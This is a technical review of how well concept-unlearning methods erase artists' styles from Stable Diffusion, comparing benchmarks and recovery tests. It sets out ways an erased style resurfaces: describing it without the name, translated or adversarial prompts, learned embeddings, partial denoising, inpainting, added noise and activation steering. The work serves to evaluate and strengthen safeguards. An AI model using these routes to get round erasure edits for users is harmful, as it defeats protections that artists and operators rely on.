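The EMMA benchmark covers 206 targets, including the styles of 40 famous artists from Raphael to Warhol. ChatGPT wrote five one-sentence descriptions of each style without the artist's name, then expanded each into a longer version. The models generated 30 images per prompt, and a classifier with 129 possible labels checked them for the target style.

The table gives the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target, so lower is better for the unlearned models. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised other artists' styles when a prompt named them.

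| Model | Artist's name | Short description | Long description | Other styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 67.8% | 18.6% | 10.9% | 67.5% |
| ESD | 1.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 31.3% |
| UCE | 4.7% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 39.7% |
| MACE | 3.6% | 11.6% | 6.9% | 62.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 13.6% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 39.5% |

ESD's unlearning accuracy (UA) drops from 98.3% with names to 93.5% with short descriptions. This small drop understates the loss, because the original model rarely produced the right style from a description and so there was much less to remove. ESD eliminated 97% of the target images that the original model made from names, but only 65% of those it made from short descriptions. For MACE, the figures were 95% and 38%.

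Wei and colleagues conclude that erased concepts often resurface when a prompt describes them, but their results support this more strongly for everyday objects than for styles. After MACE removed an object, it appeared in 1.4% of images when the prompt named it and in 29.5% when a long description replaced the name. For styles, no method in the table exceeded 13.5% when the prompt used a description.

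The classifier may have mislabeled some of those images. It found the target style in only 1.7% of ESD's images from prompts that named the artist, so few of those can be errors. Descriptions are harder to judge because they may produce a painting from roughly the right period, and a classifier could label any hazy river scene "Monet". Testing a retain-only model would show how often this happens, but Wei and colleagues compared the unlearned models only with the original.

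ESD's rates may also be low because it responds poorly to any request for a painting style, since it lost more than half of its ability to draw other artists' styles. MACE's results are easier to interpret because it kept nearly all of that ability. It had almost stopped drawing the target style when prompted with the artist's name, but it still drew that style from short descriptions about three fifths as often as the original model did. This is fairly good evidence that MACE mainly broke the link between the artist's name and the style.

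### How editing a name affects a description

UCE never sees a description during unlearning, yet it more than halved the number of target images from short descriptions. The formula for its edit suggests why. Suppose that UCE erases a single vector $c$, which stands for the artist's name, and replaces it with $c_*$. Solving for the new matrix gives

$$W-W^{\text{old}}=W^{\text{old}}(c_*-c)\,c^{\top}N^{-1},\qquad N=cc^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}$$

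Now let $d$ be a vector from a prompt that describes the style. Multiplying both sides by $d$ shows that the edit changes it by a fixed fraction of the change to the name:

$$(W-W^{\text{old}})\,d=k\,(W-W^{\text{old}})\,c,\qquad k=\frac{c^{\top}N^{-1}d}{c^{\top}N^{-1}c}$$

If $k$ is 0, the description works as before, and if $k$ is 1, the edit changes the description's keys and values as much as the name's. The size of $k$ depends on how much the two vectors overlap, after allowing for the protected concepts. A word like "impasto" might overlap a good deal with "Van Gogh", and "thick paint" less, so a user could get around the edit by choosing plainer words.

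*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* proves a related result for concepts that the edit is supposed to protect, where this spillover counts as damage. The overlap that makes the edit affect a description of Van Gogh can also make it damage Gauguin's style. This may partly explain why MACE, which damaged other styles least, left so much of the target style available through descriptions. But four methods are too few to establish a rule, and Concept Ablation did badly on both counts.

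### Longer prompts and other languages

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 targets, ten of them artists' styles, with 16,000 prompts each. For each target, about 10,000 prompts are in English, and 5,000 are translations of 1,000 of the English prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. A search program produced the remaining 1,000, so they are a different kind of test.

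The style prompts vary the subject and generally keep the artist's name. A language model, told to leave out techniques such as brushwork, listed things that recur in the artist's work and then wrote scenes around them. One prompt describes a busy Paris street "in the thick, heavy impasto of Van Gogh". The prompts therefore test whether a removal still works with realistic wording, but not whether the image generator can produce the style without the name.

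The table shows the share of images in which InternVL2.5, a vision-language model, detected the target style, averaged over the ten artists. Selective Amnesia trains the image generator to replace the target style with a substitute while limiting changes to the weights that matter most for its other outputs.

| Model | English prompts | Translated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 63.8% | 43.8% |
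| Concept Ablation | 41.3% | 23.5% |
| UCE | 36.3% | 20.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 21.3% | 10.3% |
| Selective Amnesia | 19.9% | 10.3% |
| MACE | 19.6% | 7.5% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| RECELER | 3.8% | 1.2% |

UCE's 36.3% corresponds to a UA of about 64%, compared with 95.3% for named prompts in EMMA. The longer prompts may explain part of the gap, since the words around a name can also suggest the artist. Errors by the judge, InternVL2.5, may explain another part. In a check on five art movements, it recognised 82.5% of images in the right style and wrongly accepted 4.7% of the others. RECELER's 3.8% is below that false-positive rate, so its images may contain almost no trace of the styles.

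Translating the prompts did not bring the styles back. Every model produced them less often than in English, and the unlearned models' rates fell by more than the original's. UCE, for example, produced the styles 57% as often as the original model in English and 46% as often in translation. But the translated prompts probably still contained the word that the methods had been trained to suppress, because names like "Monet" are spelled the same in French and Italian.

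Translating a prompt can still bring back other erased concepts. After Concept Ablation removed Taylor Swift, her face appeared in 2.1% of images from English prompts and 44.4% of images from translated ones. There was no comparable increase for the ten styles. A language that writes artists' names in another script would be a stronger test, if the original model could produce the style from those prompts.

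### Training on more than one phrase

Because removing a name may not affect other wordings, one response is to train on many of them. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a keyword is only one of many wordings that lead to a concept. "Barack Obama" and "the first Black U.S. president" produce the same face, but training on the name does not directly train the model to change what it generates for the second phrase. A single word can also be too broad. Removing "man" can damage "woman", because the two concepts share many features, including faces and bodies.

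Their method adds a context $b$ to both the target words $e$ and the substitute words $a$. With the star again marking the original model, training reduces the average of

$$\big\|\epsilon(x_t,\,b+e)-\epsilon^*(x_t,\,b+a)\big\|^2$$

over many contexts. "Barack Obama waving" should then give what "a man waving" gave before. For methods like UCE, which edit matrices directly, this approach removed too much, because the edit also suppressed the contexts themselves. Pham and colleagues instead blend the name's vector with those of related words, such as "a painting" for an artist. They give the related words a weight of only 0.1%, since larger shares quickly harmed other concepts.

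More variety doesn't always improve removal. In tests on the actor Henry Cavill, short scenes worked better than the bare name, but the longest and most detailed scenes made removal less effective. Pham and colleagues think the extra people and objects obscured the signal from the name.

To test style removal, they removed the style of the illustrator Kelly McKernan with five existing methods, each with and without varied prompts. The training prompts changed the subject, for instance to a fox with a bushy tail, but kept the phrase "in the style of Kelly McKernan". Varied prompts improved removal for two methods, made no clear difference for one and weakened it for two. They also helped preserve the styles of 24 other artists with four of the five methods. On this evidence, varied prompts make style removal more precise rather than more thorough.

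All those prompts contain the name, so the training never directly covers prompts that omit it. Pham and colleagues tested a description without a name, but for the video-game character Mario rather than a style. The prompt asked for a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, thick moustache and blue overalls. A vision-language model rated how closely the images resembled Mario, on a scale converted to 0 to 100. With AP, one of the five methods, varied prompts lowered the score from 38.13 to 33.75.

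That improvement is small compared with the one for named prompts. On a test set of 1,000 images from both kinds of prompt, AP's score fell from 12.70 to 8.60. If 200 of those images came from the description, the score for the rest must have fallen from about 6.3 to 2.3. Varied training would then have removed nearly two thirds of what named prompts still produced, but only about a tenth of what the description produced.

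Mario is also easy to describe, since a red hat and blue overalls are almost enough to identify him. A matching test for McKernan would need a sentence that distinguishes one illustrator from dozens of others who use similar colours and subjects, and a judge who could tell them apart.

### Stars without the brushwork

Many descriptions of an artist mix how the pictures look with what they show. One EMMA prompt for Van Gogh includes starry nights, sunflowers, cypresses, and the towns of Arles and Saint-Rémy, along with impasto and vibrating colours. An unlearned model could follow the subjects in that prompt but not the style, producing a photorealistic image of a cypress under the stars. A judge might still label the image "Van Gogh" because of its subject alone, and CLIP scores can have the same problem.

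Using a painting's title in the prompt makes the result even harder to interpret. *The Starry Night* describes a subject, but it also nearly names Van Gogh, because captions often give the title and the painter together. If the model generates a swirling sky, it may have retained his style or only memorized that one painting. *Sunflowers* has the opposite problem, because the word appears in many captions that have nothing to do with him.

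One prompt in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark shows how a judge can confuse an artist's appearance with his style. The prompt describes Édouard Manet at a table outside a café and doesn't mention his style. InternVL2.5 compared the resulting image with the original model's images for the same prompt and judged that Manet's style was present. Its reasons included brushwork and colour, but also the sitter's beard, hat and pose.

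A tester can separate style from subject by varying them independently, as UnlearnCanvas does with its filters. For example, the tester could ask for a cypress under the stars and a bicycle in a garage, each as a plain photograph and as a painting with thick, curved strokes. If the judge labels the photograph of the cypress as Van Gogh, it is reacting to the subject, but the same label on the painted bicycle means the model has probably kept some of his style.

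Mixing up style and subject can also make forgetting look more complete than it is. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied harmless things that often appear alongside a target, such as stars for Van Gogh. People checked the generated images and found that models often failed to draw stars after existing methods were used to unlearn his style. The likely cause is that the text encoder gives similar vectors to words that often occur together, the same overlap that $k$ measures in UCE's edit.

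Kim and colleagues also built an automatic check that uses CLIP to compare each image with "stars" and 80 everyday objects, and counts the image as a success if "stars" matches best. Across methods and targets, the scores correlated with the human counts at 0.905. This is a more reasonable use of CLIP than scoring a style, because stars are an object that captions mention directly. Their unlearning method collects words associated with pictures of the target, discards those too close to the target, and trains the model to keep the rest. It preserved stars much better than the other methods.

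A model that can't draw stars will fail any prompt that relies on a night sky to describe Van Gogh's style. The tester may conclude that the model has lost the style, although it might still paint a wheat field or a chair the way he did.

Unlearning a style seems to do less damage to ordinary subjects. Moon and colleagues checked whether unlearned models still drew the other objects in a prompt that named the artist, such as the jug, rosemary and book in a still life after Cézanne. Averaged over ten styles, the original model drew 57.0% of these objects, compared with 55.6% after unlearning with ESD and 60.1% with UCE. Some individual cases were worse. After RECELER removed Cézanne's style, the share of objects drawn from prompts naming him fell from 69.6% to 40.9%.

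### Who writes the prompts

A model that often produces a style from a description has not lost the ability to produce it, even if its unlearning accuracy (UA) is high for prompts that name the style. If the model doesn't produce the style from a description, that is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because the tester may have chosen the wrong words.

Many of the EMMA descriptions probably used the wrong words to elicit the target style. The original model produced that style from only 18.6% of the short descriptions and 10.9% of the long ones, so most of the images could not have revealed residual knowledge. Four native English speakers who saw a sample of the descriptions also missed some, picking the right artist from five options 80% of the time.

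Suppose one of five descriptions always produces the style in the original model and the other four never do. An unlearned model that still always produces the style from that one description would have a UA of 80%, even though the test detected no loss. Dropping the other four descriptions would lower its UA to 0%. Pham and colleagues keep only the training prompts that reliably produce the target, and testers could filter their prompts the same way.

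Filtering can't add a wording that nobody thought of. ChatGPT's descriptions of Van Gogh rely on the vocabulary of museum labels, but a generator may respond better to a phrase few people would write. There is also plenty of this vocabulary for famous painters, while a living illustrator may have almost none. A weak result for an illustrator could mean that the style is gone or only that English has no ready words for it.

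A user who wants an imitation can succeed even if most attempts fail. At ESD's rate of 6.5% for short descriptions, if every image had the same independent chance, someone who made 30 images would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one that the classifier assigns to the artist. In practice, some descriptions will work much better than others, and a user who finds a good one can keep using it.

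## Tests that give the model part of a picture or a searched-for input

Prompt tests can miss a style the model can still produce if nobody tries the right words. Testers can instead search automatically for an input that produces the style, or give the model part of a picture to finish. These tests detect more, but they also supply information about the style, so some of the style in the result may come from the input rather than the model.

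Lu and colleagues applied several such tests to seven unlearning methods and generated more than 100,000 images. The unlearning targets were ten kinds of object and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol).

### Avoiding a style or destroying it

The tests were designed around a distinction between avoiding a concept and destroying it. Bayes' rule gives a compact way to write the difference. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

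$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model makes the picture without any prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ measures how well the prompt fits the picture. Guidance strengthens $p(c\mid x)$. A method that avoids Van Gogh changes only $p(c\mid x)$, so his name no longer produces his style, but another input still might. A method that destroys his style lowers $p(x)$ for every picture in that style, making those pictures unlikely under any prompt.

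The published abstract by Lu and colleagues defines destruction as a lower "unconditional likelihood", meaning the likelihood that the model generates the concept without a prompt. Their preprint referred only to the likelihood of generating the concept, which a method that only blocks the name would also reduce. Neither version is easy to check directly. Few of a generator's unprompted pictures look like Van Gogh's even before unlearning, so counting them would reveal little. Lu and colleagues instead infer what a method did from how easily the model can be made to generate the target again.

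Two of the seven methods aim at destruction. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the network gets worse at removing noise from pictures of the target. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to produce the target more often, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-1.75\,(\theta_{\text{target}}-\theta)$$

STEREO and RECE look for inputs that still produce the target after a first round of unlearning, and remove those as well. The other three methods are UCE and the two variants of ESD.

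The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the target. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the model should have kept. The classifier found the target in 78.0% of the original model's images.

| Method | Target named | Learned embedding | Added noise | Finishing a picture after 5 of 50 steps | Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | Other concepts |
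|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods had an unlearning accuracy (UA) above 95% when the prompt named the target. With ESD-x, the target appeared in 3.6% of images under such prompts. It appeared in 65.9% with a learned embedding (about 84% of its original rate), 30.7% with added noise, and 54.8% when the original model ran the first ten steps and ESD-x ran the rest.

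These percentages are much better evidence about objects than about styles. Parts of the paper describe them as averages over all 13 concepts, but according to the appendix they cover only the ten objects, and CLIP similarity was used instead of a classifier for the three styles. The paper gives no separate numbers for styles, and its evidence that they return is mainly example pictures.

The versions of ESD may also have been weaker than usual, because Lu and colleagues trained them for 200 updates, compared with 1,000 in the paper that introduced the method.

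Gradient ascent, STEREO and Task Vector resisted most of the tests, but they also did the most damage to other concepts. General damage can't explain all of their resistance. After gradient ascent, the model still drew other concepts recognisably in 52.2% of images but finished a picture of the target correctly in only 3.2% of cases, so something specific to the target had changed.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods don't divide neatly into two groups. STEREO resisted the search for an embedding almost as well as gradient ascent did, but it produced the target in about a fifth of the pictures it finished after ten steps. Because STEREO trains against inputs found by search, its resistance to another search is weaker evidence that it destroyed the knowledge than the same score from a method trained without such inputs.

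### A word that the computer finds

Lu and colleagues used textual inversion to learn their embeddings from 100 pictures of each target. The same search method failed to recover Van Gogh's style from the art-free model.

In the workshop paper *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues suggest three reasons why this was their most effective test: the search has access to the model's weights, learns from real examples of the target, and can choose vectors that match no existing word.

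This help makes the result harder to interpret, because the search may also succeed by combining what the model learned from other painters. The 0.6% for gradient ascent shows that 100 pictures are not enough to recover the target from every model. A retain-only model would be a better control, because unlearning hasn't damaged it, but Lu and colleagues didn't test one.

For UCE, there is a mathematical reason to expect the search to work. When UCE replaces a single vector, its edit to every key and value matrix can be written as

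$$W=W^{\text{old}}A$$

with the same matrix $A$ in every layer. Unless $A$ happens to flatten some direction completely, one can always undo it from the input side. Some other vector will then pass through the edited layers and come out with exactly the keys and values that "Van Gogh" used to have. The search adjusts the input to the text encoder, not its output, so it may not reach that vector exactly. But UCE's 71.2%, the highest score in the column, is close to the original model's 78.0%.

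ESD-x also changes only the cross-attention layers, and its score is nearly as high. ESD-u changes the rest of the network and scored 31.8%, less than half as much. This fits the idea that a different text vector can easily bypass a removal that changes only the layers where text enters.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) also reports that existing methods reliably suppress concepts under ordinary prompts, but that the concepts often return when the model is given learned embeddings or starting noise computed from a picture. In one setting, they returned in more than 90% of cases. Starting noise computed from a picture can contain most of that picture, so results obtained with it need a control even more than results from learned embeddings do.

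Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods with adversarial prompting, which searches for extra tokens to add to the prompt. It lowered every method's unlearning accuracy (UA) below 60%, and UCE's fell from above 90% to below 50%.

### Finishing a picture that another model began

*Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to score unlearning with partly denoised images. The original model runs the first denoising steps with a prompt that names the target. The unlearned model then completes the remaining steps on the same image with the same prompt.

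One test has the original model run some of the generation steps and the unlearned model finish the picture. It varies the original model's share of the steps and compares the finished pictures with two reference sets, one made by each model alone. The Concept Retrieval Score measures how similar the finished pictures are to the original model's in their internal representation. The Concept Confidence Score estimates the probability that they belong with the original model's pictures rather than the unlearned model's.

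In one example from Sen Sharma and colleagues, ESD-x had removed Van Gogh's style from a model. With the prompt "Starry Night by Van Gogh", the style came back when the original model ran the first quarter of the denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The same share brought back a dragon in the style of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski after Concept Ablation had removed his style. The researchers conclude that such methods conceal a concept by separating it from its prompt.

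Lu and colleagues used an even shorter start. In one case they show, UCE had removed Van Gogh's style, but it returned after the original model had completed only the first 5 of 50 steps.

By one measure, five denoising steps provide very little information about the picture. The formula for adding noise multiplies the picture by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. With Stable Diffusion's usual settings, this factor is roughly 0.13 after 5 of 50 steps and 0.2 after 10, so noise still dominates every individual number in the partly denoised image.

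However, averaging over an area reduces the noise while preserving the picture's broad colours. A patch covering about a tenth of the compressed image has 400 numbers in each of the four channels. Averaging the numbers in one channel divides the noise by 20, to about 0.05, while a colour that is uniform across the patch keeps its strength of 0.13 or 0.2. The half-finished image can therefore already determine where the sky is, how bright the moon is, and whether the whole scene is blue and yellow, though it contains almost no usable detail about individual brushstrokes.

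This matters more for styles than for many objects. Much of what makes a picture look like *The Starry Night* is its palette and the broad sweep of its sky, which the original model may have supplied. The short, thick strokes come later, so they are better evidence of what the unlearned model can do by itself. A judge that gives the whole picture one label can't assess the strokes separately from the palette and sky.

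The other methods provide a partial control. Given the same kind of half-finished image, the gradient ascent model turned only 3.2% into the target after ten steps, compared with 62.1% for UCE. The half-finished image alone therefore did not determine the result, and UCE's model must have contributed a good deal. But gradient ascent may also have damaged the model's general ability to finish pictures, which could be tested with half-finished pictures of other concepts.

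A retain-only model, trained only on the data to be kept, would be the natural comparison for styles. The art-free generator can't simply finish Stable Diffusion's half-finished images, because Ren and colleagues trained its compression network from scratch and its compressed images have a different format. A model that started from Stable Diffusion's weights and was retrained without one style could finish them, though it might already be able to imitate the painter.

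Varying the share of steps that the original model runs, as Sen Sharma and colleagues do, is more informative than testing a single handover point. If the original model runs every step, any unlearned model will appear to have kept the style, so all of them fail the test at some share. The useful figure is how much smaller that share is for the unlearned model than for a retain-only model, which never learned the style. If the unlearned model needs the original to run 10% of the steps before the style appears, and the retain-only model needs 60%, most of the style came from the unlearned model.

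### Filling in a missing piece

In inpainting, a model fills a hole in a picture to match the rest. Lu and colleagues used pictures of the target made by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and cut a square out of the middle of each. The square was 225 pixels wide and the picture 512 pixels wide, so the model still received about 81% of the picture.

When Task Vector was tested with a searched-for embedding, the target returned in only 6.2% of images. But a model that had unlearned Van Gogh with Task Vector still filled in a recognisable version of *The Starry Night* when given part of the painting. Models that used STEREO or gradient ascent produced little that made sense in the missing part.

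The surroundings explain some of this. A model that has learned to continue patterns can extend swirling blue strokes into a gap even if it retains nothing about Van Gogh. If the hole had covered a feature that the rest of the picture didn't imply, such as a particular spiral or steeple, and the model had drawn it in the right place, that would show that the model retained something about the painting. But retaining one very famous image is different from being able to paint a bicycle in Van Gogh's style.

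The classification scores for inpainting are nearly useless as a measure of what the model kept, because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the 81% that the model didn't draw. The classifier recognised the target in 77.7% of pictures filled in by the original model. It still did so in 61.7% of those filled in by the model unlearned with gradient ascent, although that model almost never produced the target in any other test. The other unlearning methods scored between 63.8% and 69.1%. Running the classifier on pictures with a plain grey square in the middle would show how much of each score came from the surroundings.

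Lu and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity inside the hole only, which avoids the problem. The original model scored 29.5 and the unlearned models scored as follows:

| Method | CLIP similarity inside the hole |
|---|---|
| UCE | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 26.8 |
| RECE | 26.3 |
| Task Vector | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 22.7 |

The order of the scores doesn't fit the division into avoidance and destruction very well. In the workshop paper, Lu and colleagues reported that destructive methods were significantly worse at inpainting than avoidance methods, and took this as evidence that destructive methods remove knowledge. In the later figures, ESD-u, which they classify as avoidance, scored lower than both gradient ascent and Task Vector. The standard deviations are around 3 points, so many of these differences are small compared with the variation.

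An invented style would make a good control for copying from the visible part of a picture. A tester could apply a new image filter to some photographs, cut holes in them, and measure how well the unlearned model fills the holes in a style that it can't have learned. If it continues Van Gogh's style no better than the invented one, copying is enough to explain the result.

### More noise and more attempts

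Stable Diffusion's standard sampler in these tests is deterministic, so the starting noise and the prompt fix the whole picture. Lu and colleagues tried adding fresh noise after every denoising step:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=(\tilde x_t-\alpha\,\epsilon_D)+\eta\,\epsilon$$

The part in brackets is the usual step, where $\epsilon_D$ is the noise that the network predicts, $\epsilon$ is new random noise, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the new noise. If unlearning moves the model only slightly away from the target, the added noise may let the model generate the target again. The test used the original prompt and no pictures. In one example, it recovered a church after both a learned embedding and an adversarial prompt had failed.

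This test gives the model so little information that a positive result is more convincing than one from inpainting. However, for each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images with different noise settings and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the target. Picking one of 24 images adds less than five bits of information, far too little to describe a style, but it can greatly raise the success rate.

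Suppose that each image from ESD-x has an independent 3.6% chance of showing the target, its rate without added noise, and that CLIP always picks a successful image if there is one. The chance of success in 24 attempts is then

$$1-(1-0.036)^{24}\approx 0.59$$

This is well above the noise test's 30.7%. The real figure for 24 ordinary attempts would probably be lower, because the successes may cluster in a few concepts that ESD-x removed badly. Still, the 30.7% alone doesn't show that adding noise achieved more than repeated attempts would have.

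The appendix compares the stronger noise with two ordinary random samplers, which add a moderate amount of noise at each step. With the ordinary samplers, ESD-x produced the target in about 20% of images, ESD-u in 13% to 14%, and UCE in 17% to 18%. With the stronger noise, the figures were 30.7%, 27.7% and 21.9%. Lu and colleagues don't state whether the ordinary samplers also had 24 attempts per prompt, so the increase could come from the noise, the selection, or both.

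The CLIP scores in that comparison probably contain a copying error. The three scores listed for added noise are identical to the workshop paper's scores for learned embeddings, and two of them are more than two points higher than the noise scores in the main results.

The cause of the gain matters less if the question is whether the ability survives. An ordinary change of sampler, without any pictures or searching, raised ESD-x from 3.6% to about 20%. Many people who run Stable Diffusion use a stochastic sampler, so a UA measured with a deterministic one may be too optimistic for them.

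The published version adds a test that gives the model much more help. Lu and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate, from a half-finished image, whether the target is present. At each step, they change the image to raise that estimate. This brought back traces of concepts in models that had resisted the other tests. But the classifier has learned what the target looks like, so large enough changes could lead even a retain-only model towards it.

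### What appears in place of the target

The last test gives the model only the concept's name. Lu and colleagues apply each unlearning method at increasing strength, generate 25 images per concept at each stage, and measure how far the images' average CLIP vector has moved from that of the original images.

With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily away from the erased concept and settled on one consistent replacement. Van Gogh's style degraded gradually. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the images changed more abruptly, then varied widely but moved little further as the edit got stronger. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the method leaves the guidance intact. In their account, a method that destroys only the concept still lets the name steer the model towards where the concept used to be, so it draws the nearest thing it can. When a method disrupts the guidance,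 the name no longer steers the model in any particular direction, and the result resembles its unprompted pictures.

The workshop paper calls these consistent replacements "memory sinks". To check whether unlearning had created them, Lu and colleagues used textual inversion on the unlearned model's pictures of a replacement to search for the same thing in the original model. They found it there, and both models generated it consistently.

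The retrained models in the study by Cho and colleagues also produced steady substitutes, while ESD produced plain pictures. In this respect, gradient ascent resembles retraining more than ESD does. But unlike retraining, gradient ascent badly damaged other concepts.

A consistent replacement is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because some methods, including UCE and SalUn, use one chosen in advance. Either method could leave the original style available through another input. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce consistent alternatives, and they use this test to supplement the others. Varied replacements are no more conclusive, since a model that had lost the meaning of a name might respond to it as to a random string of letters.

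## Tests of internal signals and of further training

A tester can give the model inputs found by search, or half-finished pictures. They can also change the signals inside the network, search for starting noise that produces a given picture without any text, or train the model further to see whether the style comes back.

### Adding back what unlearning weakened

While a U-Net generates an image, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every location in the unfinished image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each list as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature might respond mostly to fur and another to thick brushstrokes, but training doesn't guarantee that a feature will correspond to something people can name.

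Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used these features to build SAE-Audit, which tests whether a small change to a model's activations can bring a concept back. They trained the SAEs only on activations from the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and applied them to both the original and the unlearned model to compare the two feature by feature.

To find the features for Van Gogh, they used pairs of prompts. One asks for "rolling wheat fields under a windy sky, in the style of Van Gogh", and the other asks for the same fields as a traditional realist oil painting. Let $\mu_N$ be the average difference in a feature's strength between the two prompts in the original model, $s_N$ the spread of that difference, and $\mu_E$ the average difference in the unlearned model. Each feature gets the score

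$$V=\frac{|\mu_N|}{s_N}\,(1-R),\qquad R=\frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\ \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

In a hypothetical example, a feature has $\mu_N=2$ and $s_N=0.5$. If unlearning reduces its response to $\mu_E=0.2$, then $R$ is 0.1 and the score is 3.6. If the response drops only to 1.8, the score is 0.4. High scores therefore go to features that reliably responded to the style before unlearning and hardly respond to it afterwards.

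The test takes the ten highest-scoring features in each of three layers. While the unlearned model draws, the test adds the original model's values for these features to its activations $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ contains $\mu_N$ for the chosen features and zero for all others, $W$ converts features back into activations, $\sigma$ adjusts for the normal range of each activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added vector is the same at every location and every denoising step. The weights, prompt and starting noise are unchanged, and the test scenes are of a kind not used to choose the features.

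As a control, Shi and colleagues shuffled the same values onto thirty other features, chosen at random. If that worked equally well, any change of that size would recover the style. They count a style as recovered only if the chosen features outperform the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant.

The random features don't control for the information about the style that the chosen vector carries over from the original model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their checks shows how much it can matter. When they added the vector for cats to a model that had unlearned cats with ESD-x and prompted it for dogs, a classifier found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 with random features. The unlearned model still needed some ability to turn the vector into a picture, but a retain-only model, which they did not test,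 might have had that ability too.

### Four painters

SAE-Audit covers the styles of Seurat, Van Gogh, Monet, and the German Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier found the style after the test added the chosen features. SPEED and SDErasure are newer methods, and the versions tested here change only the cross-attention layers.

| Style | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE | SDErasure | SPEED |
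|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Kirchner | 89% | 5% | 0% | 6% | 6% | 15% | not tested |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random features produced none of the styles, except for Seurat with SDErasure, where the rate was 14%.

The gaps in the table mark cases where unlearning removed the style from too few images for the test, which uses only such images. When the original model's image was clearly in Van Gogh's style, the altered model's image still was 92% of the time with SPEED, 66% with MACE and 55% with SDErasure. The other entries are based on 16 to 40 images each, so Seurat's 94% with ESD-x means 15 images out of 16.

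Seurat's high rates overstate how much of his style returned. The classifier chose among 40 named artists and five generic labels, none of which was pointillism, the technique of painting in dots. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", the share of images labelled Seurat fell from 94% to 19% with ESD-x and from 78% to 22% with UCE. The original model's Seurat images mostly kept their label, at 75% and 89%. The dots came back in the unlearned models' images, but usually not much else that the classifier associates with Seurat. Other painters used dots too, so unlearning only Seurat does not require removing pointillism.

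The low rates for Van Gogh are partly due to a strict threshold. An image counts only if the classifier gives it a score of at least 0.951, while the threshold for the other three styles is 0.5. With UCE, the images regained on average 79% of the score they had lost through unlearning, yet only 15% of them passed. A lower threshold would risk counting images that don't show Van Gogh's style. In one version of the test on ESD-u, the images were nearly uniform orange fields, yet their average score for Van Gogh was 0.72. That classifier has only five labels, and it seems to assign Van Gogh when the others fit even worse.

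The classifier recognised only 47% of the original model's Monet images, so even a perfect recovery of the style would score about 47%. This low recognition rate can't explain the scores of zero, because about 15 of the 32 images from the ESD-x model should have passed if the test had fully restored the style. The added features clearly failed to produce a recognisable Monet, although the classifier could easily have missed faint traces of the style.

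Shi and colleagues call all these results exploratory. They tried two ways of choosing the layers, and the table shows the better outcome for each entry. They also made some other choices after seeing test results. They later rebuilt the test for cats and UCE, fixed the settings in advance and used new scenes. The success rate was 15%, compared with 76% in the first round, though the new test also kept images that the first would have filtered out. No one has run a repeat of this kind for any style.

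### Why a failed recovery proves little

A null result can depend heavily on where the tester intervenes, as the results for Seurat's style show. The test recovered his style in none of the ESD-x images with the first method of choosing layers, but in 94% of them with the second, using the same unlearned model and prompts. The first method favours the layers that respond most consistently to a style, which included a very early one. The second favours layers where the response is large compared with normal activity, and these came later in the network. Each choice of layers also required new SAEs and features, so the layers may not explain the whole difference.

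Even a perfect signal fails if it is supplied at the wrong layers. Shi and colleagues ran the original model alongside the ESD-x model and copied the original's complete activations into the first set of layers at every step. The ESD-x model still did not produce Van Gogh's style. A better choice of features could not have helped at those layers, but the failure does not show what the model could do with a signal at other layers.

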